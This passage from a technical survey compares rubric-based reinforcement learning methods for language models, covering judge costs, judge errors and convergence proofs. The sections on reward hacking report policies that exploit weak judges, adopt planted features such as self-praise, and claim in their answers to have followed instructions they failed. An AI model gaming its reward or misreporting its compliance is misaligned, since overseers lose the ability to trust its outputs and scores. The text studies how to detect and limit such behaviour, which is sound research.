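The formula follows from the size of the table of win rates. With d options there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a win rate on each of K criteria, so the number of win rates to estimate grows with d²K. Bhatia and colleagues prove that if every estimated win rate is off by at most ε, the mixture calculated from the table is worse than the best one by at most 2ε. A win rate estimated from m comparisons has a standard error of at most 1/(2√m), so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons per entry.

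The number of comparisons needed therefore doubles when the number of criteria doubles, and quadruples when the number of options doubles or the permitted error halves. For five options, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 12,500 comparisons. The driving study collected 2,500 answers on individual criteria, 50 for each entry in the table, so its estimated win rates had standard errors of up to 7 percentage points.

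Bhatia and colleagues show that when the target is at least 50% on every criterion and the required accuracy is high enough, any method that learns from randomly chosen comparisons needs about this many in the worst case. They also find that fewer are needed when there is one criterion and the judge's verdicts are nearly certain, because each comparison is then less noisy.

We can't apply the formula directly to free text, because d would be the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and random sampling would almost never draw the same pair twice. Every prompt would also need its own table.

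Language models can learn from far fewer comparisons because they generalise. When training makes one factual answer more likely, it usually does the same for similar answers, including answers to other prompts. The bound assumes no such connection between options, so it doesn't show that training a language model takes an impossible number of comparisons, or that a practical number is enough.

For a shortlist of eight sampled responses, five criteria and an error of 0.1, the formula would give 32,000 comparisons for a single prompt, whereas PROSPER made 600 judgments. Those comparisons would find only the best mixture of the eight responses. PROSPER uses a rough estimate for each prompt and relies on averaging over many prompts.

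The bound also assumes that the comparisons are random. Bhatia and colleagues leave open how many judgments a method could save by choosing its own comparisons. RLAC's critic makes such choices, as does PROSPER if it judges the later comparisons only on the worst criterion, but neither has a proof of how many judgments this saves.

### When each approach is cheaper

For a short rubric, checking every criterion usually takes less time than training a critic. With five criteria and four critic proposals per response, RLAC saves one check per response but has to generate four proposals. Even without counting the critic's training, it saves time only if a proposal takes less than a quarter as long as a check. With 30 facts and the same four proposals, RLAC saves 26 checks, so it is faster as long as a proposal takes less than 6.5 times as long as a check, again leaving out training. This is probably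 the case when each check requires looking up a claim in an encyclopedia, which is slow.

Lists of criteria can also grow during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) tests rubric methods that keep a store of criteria for each example. Of the baselines, these needed the most compute per training step, because the judge checks every response against every criterion in the store.

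A long list of criteria can sometimes be handled without an adversary. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each exam question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. They estimate the same two properties for each criterion and have the judge check only the most informative ones. With half the usual number of checks, the average score across four datasets stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, so it is less suitable when they conflict, as detail and humour did for the mushroom answers. Such conflicts are the reason for using PROSPER.

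PROSPER needs about as few judge calls as separate pointwise scoring only when M is small and the judge works in two stages. It makes most sense for a short rubric whose criteria are easier to judge by comparison, with a judge that is practical to run hundreds of times per prompt. RLAC suits long lists of criteria that take a lot of resources to check. When nobody can write the full list, as with a program's possible inputs, the alternative to RLAC's critic is a fixed set of tests, which may miss the bug.

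## What kind of judge does each approach need, and what happens when it errs?

The number of judge calls matters only if a suitable judge exists. Each approach requires its judge to answer a different question, and a judge that can answer one may be unable to answer another.

| Approach | What the judge has to decide | Can training reuse stored judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum rubric training | How well one response meets a listed criterion | Yes with DPO on fixed pairs, no with GRPO |
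| Self-play | Which of two responses is better overall | Only to train a preference model |
| PROSPER | Which of two responses is better on each listed criterion, and by how much | Only to train a preference model for each criterion |
| RLAC | Whether a response meets a criterion that the critic has just written | No, but the validator can use stored reference material |

A stored judgment stays useful as long as training still uses the response it describes. RLCF trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so its judge can finish before training starts. GRPO rewards responses that the current policy has just written, so it needs a judge throughout training. Self-play also needs one throughout, because comparisons from the last round involve an opponent that has since changed. Stored comparisons can still help if developers use them to train a preference model to judge new responses.

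PROSPER needs a preference for every criterion, so a dataset with one overall verdict per pair isn't enough. Developers could reuse the reference responses because the reference policy never changes. But each comparison also includes a response from the current policy, so Zhang and colleagues collected new judgments in each epoch.

RLAC demands the most of its judge, because the validator has to rule on a criterion that the critic may have just invented. This works for biographies because Wikipedia covers many of the claims a biography might make, and for programs because a reference solution gives an output for any input. *RLAC* suggests that the method would extend to stories and scientific text. A validator could look up some scientific claims, but it is hard to see what it could use to check whether a story's ending is convincing.

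Some judges combine a language model's opinion with an external check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built ReVeR, a pointwise judge that can run Python code. It can use a program to count words or find forbidden terms, and it assesses qualities like relevance by reading. The total score is

(number of hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101,

where a hard rule is pass or fail and a principle earns between 0 and 100. The second part is always below 1, so a response that meets three hard rules beats one that meets two, however well written the other is. Good style can't make up for a broken rule, although one hard rule can still make up for another. A judge like this could probably rule on some of the criteria that a critic invents, but Liu and Wang didn't train it against a critic.

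### Errors that averaging removes

Averaging over both orders of the responses cancels position bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge adds 0.1 to the win rate of whichever it reads first. Response A then gets 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, which average to the correct 0.5. Averaging also reduces random error. If errors are independent and a single judgment has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of PROSPER's ten judgments has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

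Neither measure helps with a bias unrelated to order or chance. A judge that overrates long answers does so in both positions, and asking it ten times mostly repeats the mistake.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Random errors do more harm under a worst-criterion rule than in an average, where they partly cancel. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 0.5 on each of five criteria, and each estimate is either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Every estimate is right on average. But the lowest of the five is 0.6 only if all five are, which happens once in 32 times, so its average is

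0.4 × 31/32 + 0.6 × 1/32 ≈ 0.41.

The bias grows with the number of criteria. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate averages 0.38 for five criteria and 0.31 for twenty.

The rule tends to select the criterion on which the judge is noisiest. This matters more than an error that lowers every policy's value by the same amount, which wouldn't affect training. Suppose the judge measures four criteria exactly, at 0.50, while the fifth has a true win rate of 0.60 but is estimated at 0.40 or 0.80 with equal probability. The rule then selects the fifth criterion half the time, although the policy does best on it. Averaging ten independent judgments of this kind reduces the frequency of this mistake to about 5%. Repeating judgments therefore helps PROSPER more than it helps a method that averages over criteria.

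PROSPER's formula adds a further pull towards noisy criteria. To a first approximation, it subtracts the variance of the win rates divided by 2β, and errors in the estimated win rates add to that variance. If β is 0.1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, they make a criterion look worse by about 0.05 with many reference responses and by about 0.02 with two. More judgments per comparison would reduce this effect, but sampling more reference responses doesn't remove it.

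The same errors can also affect which response pairs the policy learns from. PROSPER keeps the pairs with the largest gaps, and a gap may be large only because of a chance error, so the gaps in the selected pairs will overstate the true differences. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often noise determined which criterion or pair was chosen.

### Errors in the validator

RLAC is also sensitive to validator errors because its critic searches for failures. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and a biography must pass four checks. If the errors are independent, a fully accurate biography fails 19% of the time. A trained critic could make this worse by learning which true claims the validator tends to reject, since it earns a reward for each rejection. If the validator wrongly accepts some false claims, the critic earns no reward for naming them, so training doesn't discourage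 the generator from making them.

*RLAC* reports an extreme test in which random labels replaced the validator's verdicts. FactScore after training was 0.607, compared with 0.619 for the untrained model. Biographies contained slightly more correct facts than before training (19.84 against 19.62) and more incorrect ones (12.83 against 12.08). *RLAC* concludes that noisy validation destabilises training, but the score fell by only 0.012, whereas training with the real validator raised it by about 0.2. The result mainly confirms that the generator learns nothing useful from random labels. It doesn't show how much a validator that is wrong 5% or 10% of the time would reduce accuracy.

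The errors in the programming experiments were more ordinary and came from faulty and incomplete tests in the training data. RLAC still improved the Instruct model's HumanEval score, while training on a reward model lowered it from 91.5% to 89.0%. *RLAC* attributes this to the critic's continual adaptation. However, the method that ran the supplied tests also improved the average score across all benchmarks, by about half as much as RLAC did. Much of the robustness may therefore come from running programs instead of predicting whether they work.

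### How a policy exploits its judge

Training reinforces responses that score well, including those that score well because the judge made a mistake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on a weighted sum of rubric criteria, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same rubrics.

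Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that had just started to earn credit from the training judge. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
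| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even with an agreement rate of 83%, much of the credit was undeserved. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, and the untrained model met only about a quarter of them, so by a rough calculation over a third of the credit was wrong before training began. A larger policy didn't help, since the share of rejected credit also rose by about 25 points with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

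The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316. Exploiting the weak judge thus reduced the policy's gain but left its score above where it started.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting criteria that have several parts might prevent some of these errors, but it would lengthen the rubric.

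The panel isn't a perfect standard either. On medical criteria that human experts had also graded, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did (80.2 against 79.7 to 80.9 on a standard measure). The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credit given in the strong judge's runs.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the model trained on medicine with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

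On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings made without the rubric rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The content of the rubrics likely explains the decline. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. As in the earlier medical experiments on compensation between criteria, the policy could raise its score by adding material. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

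The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance and to pay special attention to false claims, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The overall rating also fell less on HealthBench's questions, by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The finding that rubric scores and overall quality can move in opposite directions is convincing, but the size of the gap depends on the questions and probably on the judges' instructions.

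### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of the judge's hidden preferences, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known preference into the reward. Their reward was a judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health.

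The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues defined the start of exploitation as the step by which both the gap between the biased and normal scores and the frequency of the feature among the highest-scoring answers had passed a threshold. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478.

Policies started exploiting a feature sooner if it tended to occur in good answers early in training. On the instruction-following data, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and exploitation began at step 478. Despite starting later, self-praise still lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On HealthBench, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with self-praise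 and rose to 47.4 without the bonus.

The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, using only the prompts, answers and scores at each step. Planted biases make such a detector easier to test, because the true starting point is roughly known.

A bonus of 0.5 is a stronger incentive than many natural biases, but Liu and Wang saw a similar failure without planting a bias. They trained policies with GRPO on several rubric-based judges. The policy trained on the most accurate pairwise judge claimed in its responses to have followed the instructions, but scored below the untrained model on IFEval. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how reliable it will be in training.

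### Hiding criteria and stopping early

A stronger judge reduces exploitation but may be too expensive to use at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce exploitation of a cheap judge. At each training step, their method ignores a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%. The judge scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion.

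They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the policy every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose price per input token is 20 times as high. The test questions came from benchmarks outside the training data. In the ordinary medical run with Qwen3-8B, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge gave these scores:

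| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. On science questions, the ordinary run peaks ten points above the later average of the run with dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would help more than adding dropout and continuing to train.

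Finding that moment normally takes the expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use a judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the difference is small, the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, by contrast, the training score kept rising until about the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked.

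Dropout is weaker when several criteria express the same requirement. If the method drops each of three such criteria with a probability of 50%, it drops all three together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block, which raised the stronger judge's score further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

POW3R had the opposite effect. It concentrates training on certain criteria by giving more weight to those on which a group's responses differ most. Its medical score late in training was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and the training judge gave undeserved credit on more criteria (42.2% against 40.4%). This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a worst-criterion rule, which concentrates the training signal even more. It is weak evidence against such a rule, because the criteria on which responses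 differ most aren't necessarily the ones on which the policy does worst. Focal Reward, which shifts weight towards unmet criteria, improved benchmark scores in its own experiments.

### What PROSPER and RLAC could add

None of these hacking studies trained a policy with PROSPER or RLAC, so we can only infer how well either method would resist hacking.

PROSPER could help when a rubric contains the right criterion but gives it little weight. In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy's pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria for what to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria for what to avoid. A rule that picked the group with the lowest pass rate would still choose the first. PROSPER compares the policy with its starting point, so it would be more likely to detect the decline in the second group and switch to it. But if no criterion mentions false claims or padding,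 no choice of weights can penalise them directly. RubricArmor is meant to close such gaps before training, while PROSPER uses the list of criteria as given.

Self-play with an overall verdict doesn't need a complete list of criteria, because the judge can consider any quality of a response. But the policy can exploit whatever the judge overrates, such as length.

RLAC is the only one of the three methods that can add a missing criterion during training, because its critic can name a problem that nobody listed. It could catch a false medical claim if the validator had a reliable source to consult. In the biography experiments with Qwen3-8B and four-sentence texts, RLAC raised FactScore, while training on a reward model without fact-checking lowered it from 0.696 to 0.654. However, checking every fact did almost as well as RLAC, so the benefit seems to come more from the fact-checking than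 from the critic.

Shan and Shao describe reward hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric, but they also warn that a rubric and a policy that evolve together can reinforce each other's errors or drift away from the original aim. RLAC's validator guards against this only where it can check the critic's proposals. It could confirm that a dosage is wrong, but no reference work lists which sentences in an answer are unnecessary. Conciseness was the quality that suffered most in the medical run. If developers let a language model judge such complaints, its biases would re-enter the reward, and the critic would get a higher reward for finding criteria on which that model wrongly rejects good answers.

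## What do the convergence guarantees promise?

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that training gets close to its goal if it runs for long enough. PROSPER and most self-play methods have one. The guarantees are hard to compare because they differ in which quantity shrinks during training, which of a run's policies they cover, and what they assume about the judge, the samples and the network.

### What gets small

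For a single criterion, the usual measure is the duality gap. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, define it as

gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π″ of P(π ≻ π″).

This gap is the highest win rate that any opponent gets against the policy, minus the policy's lowest win rate. Since the two win rates in any match add up to one, the gap equals one minus twice the policy's lowest win rate. It is zero only for a von Neumann winner. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, a policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each wins 37.5% of the time against its strongest opponent, so its gap is 0.25.

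Nobody can measure this gap exactly for a language model, because that would require finding the strongest possible opponent. Any opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on the gap, but a stronger opponent may exist, so the gap may be larger.

Other theorems show that the policy approaches the equilibrium of a regularised game, in which each player is penalised by β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the only criterion is factual detail, so the factual mushroom answer always beats the funny one, and the reference policy writes each half the time. The von Neumann winner always writes the factual answer. The regularised equilibrium writes it 99.3% of the time with β = 0.1 and 62.2% of the time with β = 1. A run with β = 1 could therefore reach the regularised equilibrium and still have a gap of 0.38 in the original game. Developers may want this pull towards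 the reference policy, but these theorems then don't guarantee convergence to the von Neumann winner.

PROSPER's theorem concerns the shortfall in game value, V(π*) − V(π), where π* is a policy with the highest value. For one prompt, a value of v means that on every criterion the policy's win rate against any opponent π′ is at least

v − β KL(π′, π_ref).

In the mushroom game with two criteria, β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the best value is 0.319. An opponent that always writes the funny answer has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the reference policy. Subtracting β times this divergence from the value leaves 0.25, so the best policy wins at least 25% of the time against this opponent on either criterion. The guarantee weakens as the opponent moves away from the reference policy. If an opponent writes only responses that together make up 1% of the reference policy's output,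 its KL divergence is at least 4.6. The amount subtracted is then at least 0.46, which puts the guaranteed win rate below zero.

### Average, best and last iterates

Each round of training produces a new policy, called an iterate. Developers usually release the last one. A guarantee for the average iterate instead applies to a mixture that picks one of the saved policies at random for each response. A guarantee for the best iterate means that at least one of the saved policies is good, but it doesn't show which one.

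Self-play guarantees often cover only the average policy because the current policy can keep circling the solution, as in the cycle of A, B and C. For example, if the policy starts at the 50-25-25 mixture, the von Neumann winner's KL divergence from the policy rises from 0.057 to 0.061 after one self-play update with a step size of 1. In this game, no such update can reduce this divergence, however small the step.

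EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, solves this problem by looking ahead. It first makes a trial update, then returns to the starting policy and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. In the example, without the pull towards the reference policy, the real update lowers the divergence from 0.057 to 0.053. The trial policy produces C more often, so the real update slightly raises B's relative probability.

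SPPO's experiments ran for three rounds. Serving an average of the models from so few rounds is easy, but a guarantee for three rounds is weak. Storing a copy from each of ten thousand rounds would take about 140 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter.

### What the self-play methods guarantee

The table combines Zhou and colleagues' comparison with later results from *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025). T is the number of rounds and ε is the permitted duality gap. A dash means that the comparison or paper gives no such result.

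| Method | Policy covered | Regularised game | Original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO | Average | – | About 1/ε² rounds |
| Online mirror descent | Average | Error of about 1/T | About 1/ε² rounds |
| ONPO (optimistic mirror descent) | Average | – | About 1/ε rounds |
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | Last | Error of about 1/T | – |
| INPO | Last | Error of about 1/T, if the policy stays near the reference | – |
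| Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) | Last | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round | Converges eventually, with no stated rate |
| EGPO | Last | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round | About 1/ε rounds |
| Self-play policy gradient | Last | Error shrinks by a constant factor with exact gradients, if β is large enough | – |
| Proximal-point version | Last | Converges without a minimum β | – |

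For a gap of ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 rounds and 1/ε is 100. These counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, including ln |Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. With three possible responses, ln |Y| is 1.1. With responses of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, it is about 24,000, so for language models this omitted factor can matter more than the difference between 1/ε and 1/ε².

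EGPO's constant-factor rate depends even more strongly on |Y|. With exact win rates, the remaining KL divergence is multiplied by 1 − ηβ each round, and the theorem requires a step size η of at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). With three responses and β = 0.1, η can be 0.14, and the divergence halves every 49 rounds. For the long text, η would have to be around 10^−10,600, and the policy would never noticeably change.

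If the win rates contain random errors with variance σ², the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more training:

4σ² ln(3|Y|) / β.

For three responses, β = 0.1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 0.88, about 15 times the divergence of the 50-25-25 mixture in the example. EGPO's result for the original game assumes no errors.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for ten epochs. Although the theorem covers the last iterate, they compared the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference policy. EGPO's checkpoints, from epochs 5 and 8, won 56% to 58% of comparisons with those from online mirror descent and 51% to 53% with those from MPO. The results support EGPO as a training method, but they don't show whether its last policy is the one to release.

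A method can also converge without a theorem guaranteeing it. Online mirror descent's guarantee covers only the average, but in simulations with few responses and exact win rates, it converged about as fast as EGPO when β was large. The pull towards the reference policy probably damps the circling.

### Guarantees for neural networks

Most of these theorems assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't possible with a neural network. The policy's value is also no longer a convex function of the parameters, and training could stall at a poor policy.

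Tiapkin and colleagues analyze the convergence of self-play policy gradient, which trains one policy on comparisons between its own responses. They assume, roughly, that the gradient can be small only when the policy is close to the best one, apart from an error due to the network's limitations. With exact gradients, the gap between the policy and the best one then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a level determined by that error.

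The guarantees also require β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, to be above a threshold. The policy is its own opponent, so each update changes the best response to it, and a strong pull limits that change. When comparisons are sampled, the proof requires larger batches as training continues.

The proximal-point version removes the threshold on β by keeping the policy close to a snapshot of itself, as well as to the reference policy, during training. The procedure then takes a new snapshot and repeats. A practical variant, Nash Prox, replaces the snapshots with a moving average.

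These results are closer to real training than theorems that assume each response's probability can be adjusted separately. Tiapkin and colleagues verify their assumptions for policies with one parameter per response and for some more general families, but a large language model may not satisfy them. Both results also cover only one criterion, where the two players are interchangeable.

### PROSPER's theorem

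PROSPER's guarantee covers several criteria. After T rounds, Zhang and colleagues prove, at least one policy π̂ from the run satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ O( √(1/T) + √(C ε) ).

In this formula, ε is the average squared error of the regression that updates the policy. C is the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses, so it is large if the best policy often writes a response the reference policy rarely writes.

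The proof begins with the concavity of V. For a concave function, the straight line along the gradient never underestimates how much there is to gain, so a policy's shortfall is at most

(average of g over responses from π*) − (average of g over responses from the current policy),

where g is PROSPER's gradient. This turns the game into a sequence of simpler problems, each with a fixed reward g.

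The next step tracks the KL divergence of π* from the current policy. If π* has an advantage under g, a mirror descent update reduces this divergence by the step size times that advantage, apart from a small correction. The divergence can't fall below zero, so π* can't keep a large advantage for many rounds. Summing over all rounds bounds the average advantage, and therefore the average shortfall.

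A real update only approximates mirror descent. The regression is accurate on responses from the current and reference policies, but the proof needs accuracy on responses from π*. The ratio C converts one into the other. The result is

average shortfall ≤ 2A √(ln |Y| / T) + √(10 C ε),

where A is the most that any response's fitted gradient can differ from the policy's average. With a perfect fit, A is at most 1. At least one policy must do as well as the average, which gives the theorem for the best iterate. Because V is concave, the mixture of all the policies also does at least as well as their average value, so the same bound covers the average iterate.

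The proof doesn't require interchangeable players or the minimax theorem. It also doesn't need V to be concave in the network's parameters, but only because it assumes that the regression succeeds in every round. Zhang and colleagues write that the theorem holds "as long as supervised learning works". They don't report ε for their training runs.

### A last policy that never settles

In the mushroom game, PROSPER's policy can fail to converge. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the learner that started with 80% factual answers ends up alternating between 60% and 47% (log-odds of 0.39 and −0.11), on either side of the best policy at 50% (log-odds of zero).

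| Policy | Value | Shortfall from 0.319 |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, stopped at 0.39 | 0.271 | 0.048 |
| Last iterate, stopped at −0.11 | 0.304 | 0.014 |
| Best iterate | 0.304 | 0.014 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.302 | 0.017 |

The last policy's quality thus depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, and more training doesn't help. A step size of 0.1 reduces the shortfall to at most 0.005 in the long run, but takes 27 updates instead of two to get near the best policy. This trade-off is why the step size in the proof shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

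With only two possible answers, the theorem is informative. If the proof uses the actual starting policy instead of a uniform one, 100 rounds with exact gradients guarantee a policy within 0.05 of the best value.

### The theorem and the actual training runs

For long text, the bound is too loose to mean anything. PROSPER's responses can have up to 2,048 tokens and its model has a vocabulary of about 150,000. With A = 1 and the two epochs that Zhang and colleagues ran, the mirror-descent part of the bound is

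2 √(24,000 / 2) ≈ 220.

V always lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 220 on the shortfall excludes no possible result. The bound would fall below 1 only after about 98,000 epochs, which would take more than 80 million GPU-hours at the reported speed. The proof also requires a step size of at most 1/A. Its formula gives such a step size only if T is at least ln |Y|, so the proof does not cover training for two epochs.

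Much of this looseness arises because the proof assumes that the first policy gives every possible response the same probability, which for text would produce gibberish. PROSPER actually starts from the reference policy, and the same argument then works with ln |Y| replaced by the KL divergence of π* from the reference policy.

That helps a lot, but not enough. If the divergence is 10, the mirror-descent part falls to 0.1 after 4,000 rounds. But C is then at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, because the KL divergence can't exceed ln C. To keep the regression part below 0.1 too, the typical error in the fit would have to be about 0.0002. PROSPER's judge gives ten scores from 0 to 4 per comparison, so it measures each win rate in steps of 0.025. Averaging over prompts can reduce random errors, but an error as small as 0.0002 is implausible.

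The argument also works if π* is any other policy, so a more modest reading is that PROSPER does nearly as well as every policy close enough to its starting point. After two rounds, the mirror-descent part is below 0.1 for policies with a KL divergence of up to 0.005 from the reference policy, which is about the divergence produced by changing one answer's probability from 50% to 55%.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas the experiments estimate them from two responses per policy (M = 2). In the mushroom game, this estimate shrinks the average push towards the funny answer from 0.5 to 0.225, and averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove the bias. Even if the regression fits the average estimate perfectly, its error relative to the true gradient makes ε about 0.04. With C = 1, the regression part of the bound is then about 0.6, almost twice the best possible value in this game.

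Filtering adds another mismatch. The theorem requires a good fit on average over pairs of responses from the current and reference policies. Zhang and colleagues train only on the small share of pairs with the largest estimated gaps, and a good fit on those pairs is weak evidence of a good fit on the rest.

Even when the bound is useful, someone still has to find the best policy. PROSPER computes a rough value for each policy while choosing the worst criterion, so a first estimate needs no extra judge calls. But with M = 2 samples per prompt, this estimate is badly distorted. In the mushroom game, it averages 0.22 for the best policy and 0.16 for one that always writes the factual answer, while their true values are 0.32 and 0.07. The estimate ranks the two policies correctly but shrinks the difference between them to about a quarter of its true size. Choosing reliably would require more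 samples per prompt. With M = 8, five criteria and ten judgments per comparison, evaluating each saved policy on 500 held-out prompts would take 1.6 million judgments.

The indexing also has a small error. The theorem refers to policies 1 to T, but the proof averages over policies 0 to T − 1. This makes no difference with thousands of rounds, but with two epochs, the proof covers the starting model and the model after the first epoch, and leaves out the final one.

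PROSPER may still work well. The theorem shows that PROSPER's update points in a sensible direction and that a single trained policy can, in principle, solve a game over several criteria. Evidence that two epochs of training improve a language model has to come from the benchmark results.

### Two networks trained in turn

*RLAC* contains no convergence theorem in its main text or its ten appendices, which cover prompts, settings, repeated runs and further experiments. Its only theoretical claim is that the game between generator and critic has the same solution as maximising the probability of a fully correct response. The paper introduces this claim with "It can be shown" and cites earlier work on adversarial attacks instead of giving a proof.

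The claim holds for a perfect critic, which names a failed criterion whenever a response has one. That strategy doesn't depend on the generator, so developers who had such a critic could freeze it and train the generator with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. The difficulty comes from having to learn the critic.

A learned critic may not distinguish well between responses. In an extreme case, it might name the same criterion for both mushroom answers. If it names humour, the generator learns to write the funny answer, which lacks detail. The critic then learns to name detail, the generator switches to the factual answer, and the critic goes back to naming humour. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, although a critic that distinguished between the two answers would end it.

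The self-play theorems don't rule this out. They require interchangeable players, and a generator that writes biographies can't swap places with a critic that disputes claims. The analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues does allow for neural networks, but only with one set of parameters shared by both players. In RLAC, each network's training problem changes whenever the other learns, and neither is guaranteed to find its best response.

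RLAC's update rule, DPO, also makes a proof harder. If one response always passes and another always fails, DPO, unlike REBEL, sets no target for the gap between them. A round of training then has no exact endpoint that a theorem could describe, and the result depends on when the developers stop. RLAC could use a different update rule, but that alone wouldn't provide a convergence guarantee for two networks.

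The evidence that RLAC is stable is therefore experimental. FactScore varied little across three repeated runs. The paper also reports the same pattern of improvement for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as for the Qwen models. On the programming task, the average score was 56.5 with reference solutions from GPT-4o and 56.6 with solutions from a Qwen model. These results make it less likely that the gains depend on one lucky setup, but they can't show what would happen in much longer runs.

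Developers can also check the generator after training, whether or not the two models have converged. Suppose the validator is accurate, the generator's responses pass with probability r, and the critic misses the problem in at most a share m of flawed responses. The share of fully correct responses is then at least

(r − m) / (1 − m).

If 95% of responses pass and the critic misses 20% of flawed ones, at least 94% of responses are fully correct. If it misses 80%, the guarantee drops to 75%.

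RLAC's critic was probably much weaker than this on biographies. Late in training with the smaller Qwen model, about 60% of the claims it disputed were correct, although the trained generator still made nearly five errors per biography on the test set. If almost every biography contained an error, the critic failed to pick one out about 60% of the time, and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Measuring the miss rate directly would require checking every fact in a sample of biographies. Nobody can check a program on every input, so for programs even this assurance would depend on how thorough the tests were.
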